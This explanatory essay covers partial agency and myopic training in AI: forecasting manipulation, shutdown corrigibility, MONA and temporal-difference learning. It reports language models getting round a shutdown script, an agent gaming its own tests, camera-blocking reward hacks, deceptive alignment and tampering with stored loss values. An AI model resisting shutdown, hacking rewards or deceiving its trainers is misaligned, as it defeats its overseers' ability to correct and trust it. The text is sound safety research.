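A stable forecast may still be harmful. A paper on election polls, quoted in *Real-Life Examples*, shows that even when voters react to a published prediction, a pollster can always find one that will come true without changing who wins. Other predictions may come true only because they change the winner. A learner that ignores its influence does not choose a fixed point for its effects, so the one it reaches depends on where it started. Treutlein and Hudson count this as an advantage over a forecaster that steers, but they consider it safest to forecast only things that the forecast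 cannot affect.

### Free riders

The partial agency paradox is the puzzle of why selection does not replace such learners with full agents. To explain it, Demski argued in *Partial Agency* that the reward for manipulating the data goes largely to parts of the model that sacrificed nothing for the manipulation.

Demski considered a neural network answering a series of questions. Suppose one pattern of connections makes the answer to the first question slightly worse but makes the second question much easier. Training then strengthens every pattern that helped to answer the second question well, including those that did nothing to make it easier. The manipulating pattern gets only a share of this gain, but it alone is weakened for the worse answer to the first question. Patterns that don't worsen the first answer are strengthened on both questions. Demski called them parasites and said that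 the manipulator may fail to "make rent". The network misses a lower total loss because its parts cannot coordinate.

Reinforcement learning differs because it credits earlier actions for later rewards, so it can reinforce manipulation that lowers reward at first but raises it later.

Demski gives Solomonoff induction as an example of a method that does not treat its data points as independent but still does not learn to manipulate them. Like AIXI, it considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and favours simpler ones. It then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what happened. Suppose that on the first question of each pair, the manipulating hypothesis gives the true outcome a probability of 0.4 and a free rider gives it 0.5. The second question is then so easy that both give the true outcome 0.99. Each pair multiplies the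 odds in the free rider's favour by 1.25, so even if it began with a thousandth of the manipulator's weight, it would catch up after 31 pairs. As the manipulator loses weight, it has less influence on the system's answers, and the manipulation stops.

The argument works for the bank too. Suppose one dominant forecaster keeps the published forecast at 0, so the bank's chance of failure is 0.2 and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.20. A minor forecaster whom nobody reads can report 0.2 and lose only 0.16. It benefits from the bank being fairly safe without making the false forecast that keeps it safe. If a system weights forecasters by their record, the minor one gains influence and the published forecast rises, ending near 0.5. Treutlein and Hudson derived a related result for prediction markets. In equilibrium, a trader with little capital does best by reporting almost exactly the true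 chance, while a trader large enough to move the price has a reason to distort it. The price can therefore be less accurate than the reports of the small traders who contribute to it.

The argument depends on there being free riders. Demski noted that a part of the network that has started to plan may have none, since few other parts would know enough to profit from its strategy. In the comments, Hubinger suggested that full agents may be simpler to describe than partial ones, so a process that prefers simple hypotheses, such as Solomonoff induction, might still favour full agents. A full agent could also behave myopically during training, either because it discounts the future or because it is deceiving its trainers. Demski conceded that manipulators might be common in practice because they are simple, but his claim was about the limit of long training, where even a very simple hypothesis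 loses if it keeps making sacrifices that benefit others.

### Evolving to extinction

The same competition can also produce a worse kind of manipulation. A hypothesis gains a great deal on its rivals by bringing about something that only it predicts, whereas it gains nothing on them by making the world easier for all of them to predict. Demski made this argument in the last post of the *Partial Agency* sequence, comparing it to a species that evolves to extinction. A gene that made the air harder for everyone to breathe, but slightly less so for its carriers, would spread even as the species declined.

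In his example, a system weights its hypotheses by Bayes' rule, as Solomonoff induction does. Each hypothesis can also write messages to a diagnostic log, and the engineers pay most attention to messages from the more probable hypotheses. One hypothesis prints a stock tip that makes people do something the other hypotheses didn't predict. If it gave that event a probability of 0.9 and the others gave it 0.01, its odds relative to theirs rise ninetyfold. Over time, the hypotheses that make events as surprising as possible to the rest dominate the system. Overall accuracy suffers because each update depends only on how well a hypothesis did relative to the others.

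Some readers objected that hypotheses can't want things or compete, since in probability theory a hypothesis is a fixed description and does not act. Demski answered that in a working system a hypothesis may be running code, and that by "want" he meant only that hypotheses that help make their own forecasts come true tend to gain weight. The argument doesn't depend on the log, because hypotheses can also affect outcomes through the decisions people base on the forecasts. He was more cautious about neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of reweighting many hypotheses. The argument therefore applies to a neural network only if it behaves like a collection of competing subnetworks.

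Prediction markets have the same weakness. In the Predict-O-Matic story, for example, a trader could bet that the streets would be flooded with jelly beans and then flood them. A milder, real case occurred before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, when an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that had the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, a share in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have bought shares at the lowest price. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought moving the market was probably a lesser motive than fooling the press, and a statement from the firm's side denied that it was a motive at all. The poll may have affected more than the price, because Kid Rock soon said he would take a "hard look" at running.

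### Changing the recorded answer

The free-rider argument does not answer Wei Dai's objection to directionality. A model that overwrites the recorded answer can make it match its own output and no other model's, so it keeps the whole gain on the question it is answering.

Dai imagined that training might produce a model that plans towards its own goal, and that this goal might be to lower the loss value stored in the computer's memory. Such a model would answer a very wide range of questions well, because good answers usually lower that value. But once it understood the machine well enough, it could output a string that exploits a software flaw, take over the computer and overwrite the stored loss with a low value.

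Hubinger said he would be "very surprised" if this happened. He expected training to find goals that are simple to state in terms of the model's inputs. Evolution, for example, gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which would require a much more elaborate picture of the world. A goal about a memory location is more like the desire to spread DNA. He made an exception for models that deceive their trainers. Dai replied that simpler goals would do worse on sufficiently varied data, so enough training should eventually find the goal about the memory location. But he thought it quite plausible that a deceptive model would emerge first.

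Another reader described how a model could change after training had succeeded. At first, its goal is to give accurate answers. As it learns more about itself, it discovers where in memory the correct answers are stored and that the stored values always match the correct answers. Depending on how the model works, its goal might then shift from the answers to the memory.

Demski thought Hubinger was probably right but wanted a theory that covered Dai's case. Hubinger's answer is about which goals training is likely to find, so it gives a reason to think tampering is less likely but doesn't supply the missing direction. The answer is weakest for very capable models, which could represent a complicated goal with little extra difficulty.

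### Copies of the environment

Another commenter on *Partial Agency* proposed evolutionary algorithms as a counterexample to Demski's answer. These algorithms keep a population of models, copy the successful ones with small random changes and discard the rest. The commenter argued that, given enough time, a parameter value that lowers the loss on future questions should be more likely to survive than one that lowers it now but raises it greatly later.

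Demski doubted that the effect would last, because the value might mutate away before the end. He also asked how anyone would apply such an algorithm to a robot that learns as it goes and cannot start again. The commenter replied that a mutation to a fully myopic model is unlikely if many bits would have to change. The commenter added that non-myopic models could be dangerous even if they appeared only along the way, and that some environments can be simulated. Demski answered that a simulation gives the algorithm a place outside the environment from which to optimise it, so full agency would not be surprising there. In November 2019 the commenter added a note to the original argument, saying that it seemed incorrect and crediting Demski with showing why.

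The next year, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed experimentally that a related procedure can produce the effect when each learner has its own copy of the environment. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. An incentive to cause such a change is *hidden* if the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. The researchers built small tests in which the right behaviour was not to act on such an incentive, and checked whether changing the training method, while keeping the same loss or reward, would reveal it.

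In the first test, a model predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero at the next step. Such a guess added about 0.25 to the average squared error at the present step and made the next step easier to predict. The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent played against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating at the present step but lowered the next reward by a full point. Constant cooperation therefore averaged 0 points per step and constant defection −½. The researchers set the agent's discount factor to zero, so it was meant to maximize only the present reward, which it would do by defecting.

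Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed, making the guess that lowered their immediate score in the first test and cooperating in the second. Each learner had stayed in its own copy of the environment, so it collected the benefits of its earlier sacrifices, and population-based training selected it for those benefits.

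Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners from one copy to the next at every step, so the benefit of a learner's sacrifice goes to whichever learner arrives after it. This introduces the free riders that Demski's argument depends on, and it reduced undesirable behaviour almost to the level seen in ordinary training. The exception was in the second test, where agents in populations of 10 with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

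Population-based training's longer time horizon than the learner's was not the only cause of the failure. The method also failed when it selected after every step, even though it then judged each learner on only one reward. A second mechanism is that an agent's current action is correlated with its previous one. An agent that defects among cooperators does well for one step, and the procedure copies it. At the next step, its earlier defection lowers its reward and it may be replaced, so defection fails to spread.

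To isolate this mechanism, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning without a population. A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each action, here by averaging the rewards that followed it, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If its previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defection would have the higher average. But when an agent has been cooperating, most of its rewards for cooperation come in the good state that its previous cooperation created, which raises cooperation's average. The agent in effect treats cooperating as evidence of having cooperated, much as an evidential agent treats taking one box as evidence that the box contains a million. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, and such failures persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. The agent always learned to defect unless it started with an invented memory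 of a defection that went badly and an initial state of cooperation. Context swapping prevented all the failures.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. A recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning its users' tastes, by changing those tastes, or by losing the users who were hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and it changed the interests more overall. The extra shift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused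 less shift than ordinary training, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can exploit the incentive.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here. The copies of the environment drifted apart, so a learner that moved between them met users with different tastes, and recommendations that worked in one copy might not work in the next. The researchers called their simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". They had built it so that every recommendation increased users' interest in its topic, whether or not the learner had any incentive to cause that, so interests changed under ordinary training as well.

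## Agents trained to disregard later effects of their actions

A robot whose only goal is to make deliveries has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because it can't deliver anything once it is off. Its designers want it to raise its score by delivering parcels, not by influencing the people who could switch it off. Forecasting systems trained in the ordinary way often don't use this kind of influence, even though nobody planned for them to avoid it. A robot that plans ahead won't avoid it by default, so its designers have to build in the restriction.

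This restraint is usually called corrigibility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set for it in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Partial agency meets only some of these requirements. An agent that does not try to influence its shutdown button will not disable it, but has no reason to repair it. In *Partial Agency*, Demski hoped for a version of corrigibility that would be "a perfect fit", as adjusting beliefs to facts, but not facts to beliefs, seems to be.

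### Paying an agent for being switched off

Simple rewards and penalties tend not to produce the intended behaviour. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson describes an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal and must pass a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. Without an added reward or penalty, the agent walks straight to the goal and refuses any request. If the designers penalise refusals, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes out of its way to trigger them.

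*Utility indifference* sets the reward for shutdown at exactly what shutdown costs the agent. Let p be the probability that someone switches the agent off, V₁ the value it expects if it keeps running, and V₀ the value it expects if it stops. The designers add a payment of V₁ − V₀ whenever someone uses the switch, so the agent expects

(1 − p)V₁ + p[V₀ + (V₁ − V₀)] = V₁

and p drops out. Suppose V₁ is 10, V₀ is 2 and p is one half. Without the payment the agent expects 6, so it would sacrifice anything up to 4 to disable the switch. With a payment of 8 it expects 10 whatever happens to the switch, so it would sacrifice nothing to block it or to bring it about. Hudson credits Holtman (2020) with a proposal of this type, a term in the utility function that cancels the expected impact of a change of goal.

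A stop-gradient would give a similar result by leaving the action's effect on p out of the calculation, whereas the payment makes the score independent of p.

The reward for shutting down has to be exact, because an agent that gets too little resists shutdown and one that gets too much seeks it. Thorstad sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley (2024) about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press it. One of the conditions is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad contrasts this with his dog, which drops things it would rather eat when he asks. The natural explanation is that the dog's preference depends on whether he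 has asked.

Demski's more general objection to balanced incentives was that they do not make the selected agents indifferent. Suppose a training process exactly compensates robots for being switched off. A robot that ignores its switch then gets the same score as one that would like to stay on, provided the second never puts effort into guarding the switch. It may have had no opportunity to do so during training. The designers could therefore get either robot. Demski thought it more promising to look for processes that favour partial agents by default, as prediction does when free riders undercut a manipulator.

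Some language models have resisted shutdown, at least in one setting. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that calling up the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained that complying meant calling up the next problem.

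The models may therefore have been trying to finish the task rather than protect themselves. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved one task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of a problem. *ShutdownMod* (2026) widens the range of tests by adding shutdown requests at different points in recorded agent runs. Fixed scenarios can leak into training data, and models may then learn how to behave in them.

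### Kinds of myopia

An agent that gives no weight to the future has no reason to protect its future. Demski later tried to define this kind of myopia more exactly. Let fₙ(i) be the weight that an agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward. In what he called absolute myopia, fₙ(i) is 1 when i equals n and 0 otherwise, so each decision counts only its own reward. He also used "myopic" more broadly, for any objective where no single set of weights could serve for all the decisions. The decisions then conflict, and the agent can get less reward on every occasion than it could have had.

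*Open Problems in Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes away 10 points in the next episode. An absolutely myopic agent always presses the button. From the second episode on, it gets 1 − 10 = −9 points per episode, while an agent that never presses the button gets 0.

Hubinger and his co-author want agents that press anyway. They use refraining from pressing as a stand-in for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as its trainers want during training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards. Such a model gives up something now for a later gain, which a myopic agent should never do.

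An agent that cares only about the present episode may still refrain from pressing the button. If it expects its earlier selves to have reasoned as it does, it can treat its own restraint as evidence that the previous one refrained too, which would save it 10 points in exchange for giving up 1. The same reasoning made two copies swerve in Chicken. An agent may also refrain because it is unsure of the date. Suppose each press takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent does not know which step it has reached. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain by pressing. A model that cannot tell whether it is still in training might behave well for the same reason.

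Hubinger and his co-author therefore look for a "dumb decision theory", whose agents would defect against copies of themselves, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and never wonder which step they are at. Causal decision theory comes close, but a causal agent does worse than an updateless one in many situations, so it may rewrite itself into a different kind of agent. The two authors also point out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, and that not pressing the button is one such goal. So knowing that an agent is myopic is not enough to show that it is safe.

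Hubinger also wanted agents to be short-sighted in ways other than time. Even an absolutely myopic forecaster could gain from a false forecast about the bank, because the gain comes on the question it is answering. Hubinger therefore wanted the objective to depend only on the agent's output, not on the output's effects. He thought a goal about the state of the world too easily leads to full agency. A goal about the agent's own experience is not much better, since the agent might gather resources to run simulations of itself having the experiences it values.

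One reader added that "output" has to mean the result of the program as a mathematical object. If it meant the contents of certain memory cells, a goal about output would again be a goal about the world, and the agent could pursue it by tampering with the cells.

Demski was not convinced by the distinction between goals about the world and goals about outputs. He argued that any goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by calculating the expected value of each possible action and telling the agent to choose the action with the highest value. Hubinger agreed, and said that he meant a function of the output that does not depend on the output's consequences.

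Hudson's construction shows why the qualification matters. It starts by making the agent absolutely myopic and rewarding each action with that action's total future value under the agent's original goal. The agent now looks only one step ahead, and its reward depends only on its situation and its action. But it still makes the detour to disable shutdown requests whenever the original agent would have, because the reward already includes the value of staying on.

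Hudson then changes what the reward includes. The agent gets the ability to refuse updates at no cost, where an update is any change to its goal, including a shutdown. Let Q(a) be the future value, under the original goal, of taking action a and refusing any update sent meanwhile. The new reward is

R(a, refuse) = Q(a)
R(a, accept) = Q(a) + δ

where δ is a small bonus. Suppose that walking straight to the goal is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, and that the detour to the button is worth 8 either way. The original agent walks straight and refuses. Under the new reward, walking straight and accepting earns 10 + δ, refusing earns 10, and the detour earns at most 8 + δ. So the agent takes the direct route and lets people stop it. The bonus also deals with part of Demski's warning, since training now favours acceptance instead of being neutral. It does not discourage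 a way of blocking updates that costs nothing at all, so Hudson asks designers to make sure that any interference is at least slightly costly.

### Foresight from an overseer

The future value in Hudson's reward comes from the agent's own predictions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes it from an overseer instead. The method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. In a multi-step hack, the agent needs at least two steps together to earn the high total reward.

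At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its present reward plus all the later ones, possibly discounted by a factor γ:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces everything after the first term with a single number, Aᵢ:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without observing what the action leads to. A step that prepares a trick is therefore not rewarded for the trick's later success, though it may still be rewarded if the step itself looks useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. A MONA agent may still try to win approval by misleading the overseer about the present step.

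One experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as a programmer. The model first wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and earned a reward if they were valid and correct, however little they covered. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests, with a small penalty for long code. Both training methods gave the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also counted the program's reward toward the tests.

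After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs for each method, MONA agents earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality held-out tests. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They suspected that this instruction affected what the model tried during training.

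*Camera Dropbox* is a simpler test with a longer sequence of moves. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes into a hole in the corner. It gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole. If the intended route took 6 moves and the route that blocks the camera took 20, the agent would earn 0.94 from the first and 1.80 from the second.

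The researchers based the approval on how well an agent that plays as intended would do from each position. A MONA agent therefore gets no credit for the extra point when it moves a box in front of the camera, and the move usually leaves it further from finishing the task as intended. The MONA agent did not learn to block the camera, but agents that optimised over enough future moves did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to perform well, but even with large errors they succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

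They also trained neural networks on the task, ten times with each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released data. After ordinary training, the networks used the trick in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, they used the trick in 0.0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Another experiment started with a network that always cheated, and MONA trained it to stop. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't only keep the agent from discovering the trick.

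MONA's effect depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. If the overseer watches the full consequences of an action and rewards it accordingly, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The problem can also return indirectly. For example, if the overseer asks a prediction market how much reward the agent will eventually earn, traders who notice that the agent is preparing a trick will forecast a high reward, and the overseer will approve the preparation without understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for overseers to ask whether the action would help if the overseers carried out the rest of the plan themselves, but this limits the agent to plans that the overseers could complete. They expect it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful the action would be if the agent continued the plan, without seeing what the agent does next.

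The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a perfect solution to the task, which a real overseer would not have. Heath replaced it with two simple models, one trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath ran most settings once, for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. He notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer. His comparison of 91.5% with 0.0% uses the original data, so it is not an independent replication.

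### Whether the restriction would last

Good behaviour in training is weak evidence that an agent is myopic, because a full agent can behave the same way. Hubinger and his co-author distinguished myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the model's own reasoning disregards the future, and said that the first does not guarantee the second. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in MONA, which stops training from rewarding multi-step hacks. A model may still pursue such hacks because of goals it acquired elsewhere, such as from a character its developers tried to give it.

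A myopic agent can also take the first step of a hack by accident if that step is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. They still regard stumbling on a hack as much less dangerous than searching for one, which seems right for hacks that need many coordinated steps.

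Hubinger had also worried that full agency might be simpler to learn. Demski's free-rider reply concerned prediction, so it does little to address this worry for a robot trained by reinforcement learning. Hubinger became more optimistic. He argued that a powerful model needs a detailed picture of the world anyway, and that this picture would include a clear notion of the model's own output, so a goal defined on outputs need not add much complexity.

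Even if training produces the restriction, the agent may reason its way out of it. Shah expected this of any capable agent that is really trying to maximise a simple function of the world's history. The argument does not apply to an agent whose goal concerns only its output. An agent that merely discounts the future is less stable. If it faces a series of Newcomb problems over many years, it will want its later selves to take one box, but each of them will want both when the time comes, so it has a reason to bind them in advance. An absolutely myopic agent gives its later selves' rewards no weight, so it gains nothing by binding them. Hudson also has the agent receive its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out, which removes an incentive for the agent to alter its own goal or beliefs.

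In a later online debate with Hubinger, a critic trying to represent Eliezer Yudkowsky's views raised a harder objection. The critic argued that deception comes from the same reasoning about means and ends that makes plans effective, so a simple restriction such as myopia would remove both or neither. Hubinger replied that a myopic system can reason about distant consequences as well as any other if its task is to output what a trusted adviser would say after far more thought than any human has time for. He claimed only that the system would not add deception of its own, and that nobody should have it imitate a deceptive adviser. The critic answered that this moves the difficulty to the adviser and the accuracy of the imitation. The MONA results partly support both positions. The agent carried out many-step plans without planning them itself, but it did so because the researchers already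 had the solution and could build it into the approval.

### What the restriction costs

In 2019 Shah suspected that any partial agency people could train for would handicap powerful systems too much, if it worked at all. He is now the senior author of *MONA*, which treats the handicap as one that may be worth accepting. With perfect approval, the MONA agent is as good as the best ordinary one. If the approval reflects how well a human expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at every step. But it will probably miss good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder.

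Hudson proves that his corrigible agent achieves the original goal as well as the original agent does, provided that the same actions have the same effects whichever agent takes them. The comparison covers only the time before the first request for an update, since an agent that accepts a request may then pursue a different goal. Thornley's proposed agents compare only futures of equal length, so they gain nothing by postponing shutdown. Hudson argues that this restriction can reduce their performance and still doesn't guarantee corrigibility.

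Thorstad thinks that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have generally reduced performance a lot (a high "safety tax"), and that whether to accept this loss depends on how common resistance to shutdown is. In his view, neither the theorems nor the experiments yet show that resistance would be common where a catastrophe was at stake. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring to MONA for the systems of the time. They wanted to develop MONA before it was needed, because they expected more capable agents to learn strategies that no monitor could catch.

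## Value estimates that learn from later estimates

An agent that plans ahead needs an estimate of the reward still to come. A MONA agent gets this estimate from an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents usually learn it from experience, often by comparing their own successive estimates. When two of these disagree, the learner can change the earlier one, the later one or both. The effect of that choice can be calculated exactly in one small example.

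### Learning a guess from a guess

A *state* is the situation an agent is in at a given moment, such as a position in a board game. Its *value* is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, use a drive home to explain how to estimate values, with the driver predicting minutes instead of reward. He leaves the highway and expects to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a slow truck and expects to need another 10. He gets home 23 minutes after leaving the highway.

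He could wait until he is home and then move his estimate for the highway exit from 15 towards 23. *Temporal-difference learning* doesn't wait. Behind the truck, he has already driven for 10 minutes and expects 10 more, which makes 20, so he can move the 15 towards 20 straight away. In general, when an agent goes from state s to state s′ and receives reward r on the way, the temporal-difference error is

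δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the current estimate of a state's value and γ is the discount factor. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(s). Here δ is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5, so with a fraction of one half the estimate rises to 17.5.

Learning from later estimates lets an agent learn during a long task, or during one that never ends. Sutton and Barto report that this has usually been faster in practice than waiting for the outcome, although nobody had proved that it must be. Gerald Tesauro combined the method with a neural network in a backgammon program that eventually played better than the best humans.

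Temporal-difference learning changes only the earlier estimate. Sutton and Barto call the later one, r + γV(s′), the "better estimate" of the two, and in the driver's case it includes ten minutes of actual driving. Lowering the later estimate would also close his five-minute gap, but he would then conclude that a slow truck delays him less than he thought, only because he hadn't known about it when he left the highway.

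### The A-split example

Sutton and Barto use the A-split example to show what happens when a learner changes both estimates. The example goes back to Peter Dayan's 1992 work. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal chance and no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. There is no discounting, so the true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

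Let a, b and c be the learner's estimates, and suppose it adjusts all three to make the squared temporal-difference errors as small as possible. The expected total for one episode is

½(b − a)² + ½(c − a)² + ½(1 − b)² + ½(0 − c)²

The best b is halfway between a and 1, the best c is halfway between a and 0, and the best a is the average of b and c. The only solution is a = 0.5, b = 0.75 and c = 0.25. So the learner estimates A correctly but makes its estimates for B and C less accurate to bring them closer to A's.

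The wrong values do match each other better. With the true values, the estimate jumps by 0.5 on the first step and the second step has no error, so the squared error averages 1/8 per step. With the compromise values, each step has an error of 0.25, so the average is 1/16. But the jump from 0.5 to 1 is correct, because A's estimate is right on average and the learner has just found out which way the episode went. Minimising the mismatch penalises this jump and spreads it over two steps, which Sutton and Barto liken to "temporal smoothing".

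Temporal-difference learning treats the later estimate as fixed in each update. Only the final reward comes after B and C, so B's estimate moves towards 1 and C's towards 0. A's estimate moves towards the average of the two. Once the estimates are correct, the errors at A are +0.5 and −0.5 equally often, so they average to zero.

The damage can cause bad decisions. If someone offered an agent a sure 0.2 instead of going to C, the compromise estimate of 0.25 would make it refuse, and it would get nothing.

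Temporal-difference learning fits the definition of partial agency, though Sutton and Barto don't make the comparison because their textbook is a year older than the term. The score is the mismatch between an earlier and a later value estimate, and a learner can reduce it by changing either one. Changing both improves the score but makes the values worse, because agreement pressure damages the later estimate, which is the better of the two. Temporal-difference learning changes only the earlier estimate, in effect putting a stop-gradient on the later one. The same choice of which side to change comes up when training rewards a language model for agreement between its reasoning and its answer.

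### What the restriction costs

Sutton and Barto call the temporal-difference update a *semi-gradient* because it leaves out part of the derivative of the squared error. They stress that it is not true gradient descent, and A-split can be used to show that it does not follow the gradient of any other function either. The average changes to a and b in an episode are proportional to

(b + c)/2 − a  and  (1 − b)/2

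If both were slopes of a single function, the first would change with b at the same rate as the second changes with a. But the first changes with b at a rate of ½, and the second doesn't depend on a. So there is no single quantity that the learner improves with every average step, and the usual guarantees for gradient descent don't apply.

The method still finds the true values if the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and lowers its step size suitably. It can fail when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. Suppose the estimates for two states are w and 2w, and the transition from the first to the second gives no reward. If w is 10, the estimates are 10 and 20, so with γ close to 1 the first looks about 10 too low. Moving it a tenth of the way raises w to about 11. But this also raises the second estimate to about 22, so the error is now about 11, and the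 next update raises w to about 12.1. If the learner keeps training on this transition alone, w grows without limit.

An agent that learned from everything it did would also learn from leaving the second state. If no reward followed, that step would pull w back down. The runaway growth requires *off-policy* training, in which the learner evaluates one way of behaving using a mix of steps that came from another. Sutton and Barto use the name "deadly triad" for the combination of shared parameters, learning from other estimates, and off-policy training. Removing any one of them can prevent the instability. For example, a learner could wait for the actual outcome instead of learning from later estimates. It can't revise that outcome to fit its estimates, but waiting uses more memory and usually slows learning.

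Leemon Baird published a fuller example in 1995. It has seven states and no rewards, so every true value is zero, and the learner's parameters can represent those values exactly. The learner's estimates still grow without limit, however small its learning steps are.

Even when the method is stable, sharing parameters can make it less accurate. If the estimates are weighted sums of a state's features and training is on-policy, the mean squared error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible, or ten times when γ is 0.9.

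### Baird's case for changing both sides

Baird's remedy was to use the full derivative. In the example with w and 2w, this accounts for the later estimate also rising when w rises, so the updates lower w from 10 to about 9, then to 8.1, and eventually to zero, which is correct if no reward ever comes. His *residual-gradient* method is true gradient descent on a fixed objective, so it converges reliably with suitable step sizes, even for neural networks.

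The full version of this method minimizes the *Bellman error*, which averages the temporal-difference errors from each state before squaring them. In A-split, the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 at A average to zero, so the true values have no Bellman error and the example doesn't refute the full version. The version that gives 0.75 and 0.25, which Sutton and Barto call naive, squares each error before averaging.

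The square of an average is harder to calculate from experience. Squaring a single error at A always gives 0.25. The learner needs two independent samples of what follows A so that it can multiply their errors. The product is 0.25 half the time and −0.25 half the time, which averages to the correct value of zero. A simulator can return to A and draw a second sample, but an agent in the world normally sees only one continuation.

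Sutton and Barto object that the method is much slower than the semi-gradient in practice. Baird and Andrew Moore later proposed starting with the faster method and gradually switching to the slower one.

They also describe a variant, "A-presplit", in which the method gives the wrong values even with two samples. Chance picks the starting state, A1 or A2, after which A1 always leads to B and A2 always leads to C. The learner cannot tell A1 from A2, so it must give them the same estimate, and the sequences it observes look the same as in A-split. But a second sample from A1 leads to B again, so the errors no longer cancel, and the method again gives 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. Temporal-difference learning still gets 1 and 0.

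Their remaining objection is that data may not determine which estimates minimise the Bellman error. Suppose a learner sees a state X that pays 0, followed by a run of states that all look like Y. Each Y pays −1 except the last, which pays 1, and then X returns. There might be one Y that pays 1 or −1 at random, or two Ys that look alike, one of which always pays 1 and the other −1. In both cases the observations have the same statistics and the true value of X is 0. Estimates of zero have no Bellman error if there is one Y, but if there are two, the estimate for X that minimises the error approaches −0.5 as γ approaches 1. Lowering this estimate reduces the mismatch when the agent arrives at X from the Y that pays 1, so minimising the error again makes one estimate less accurate to bring it into line with its neighbour.

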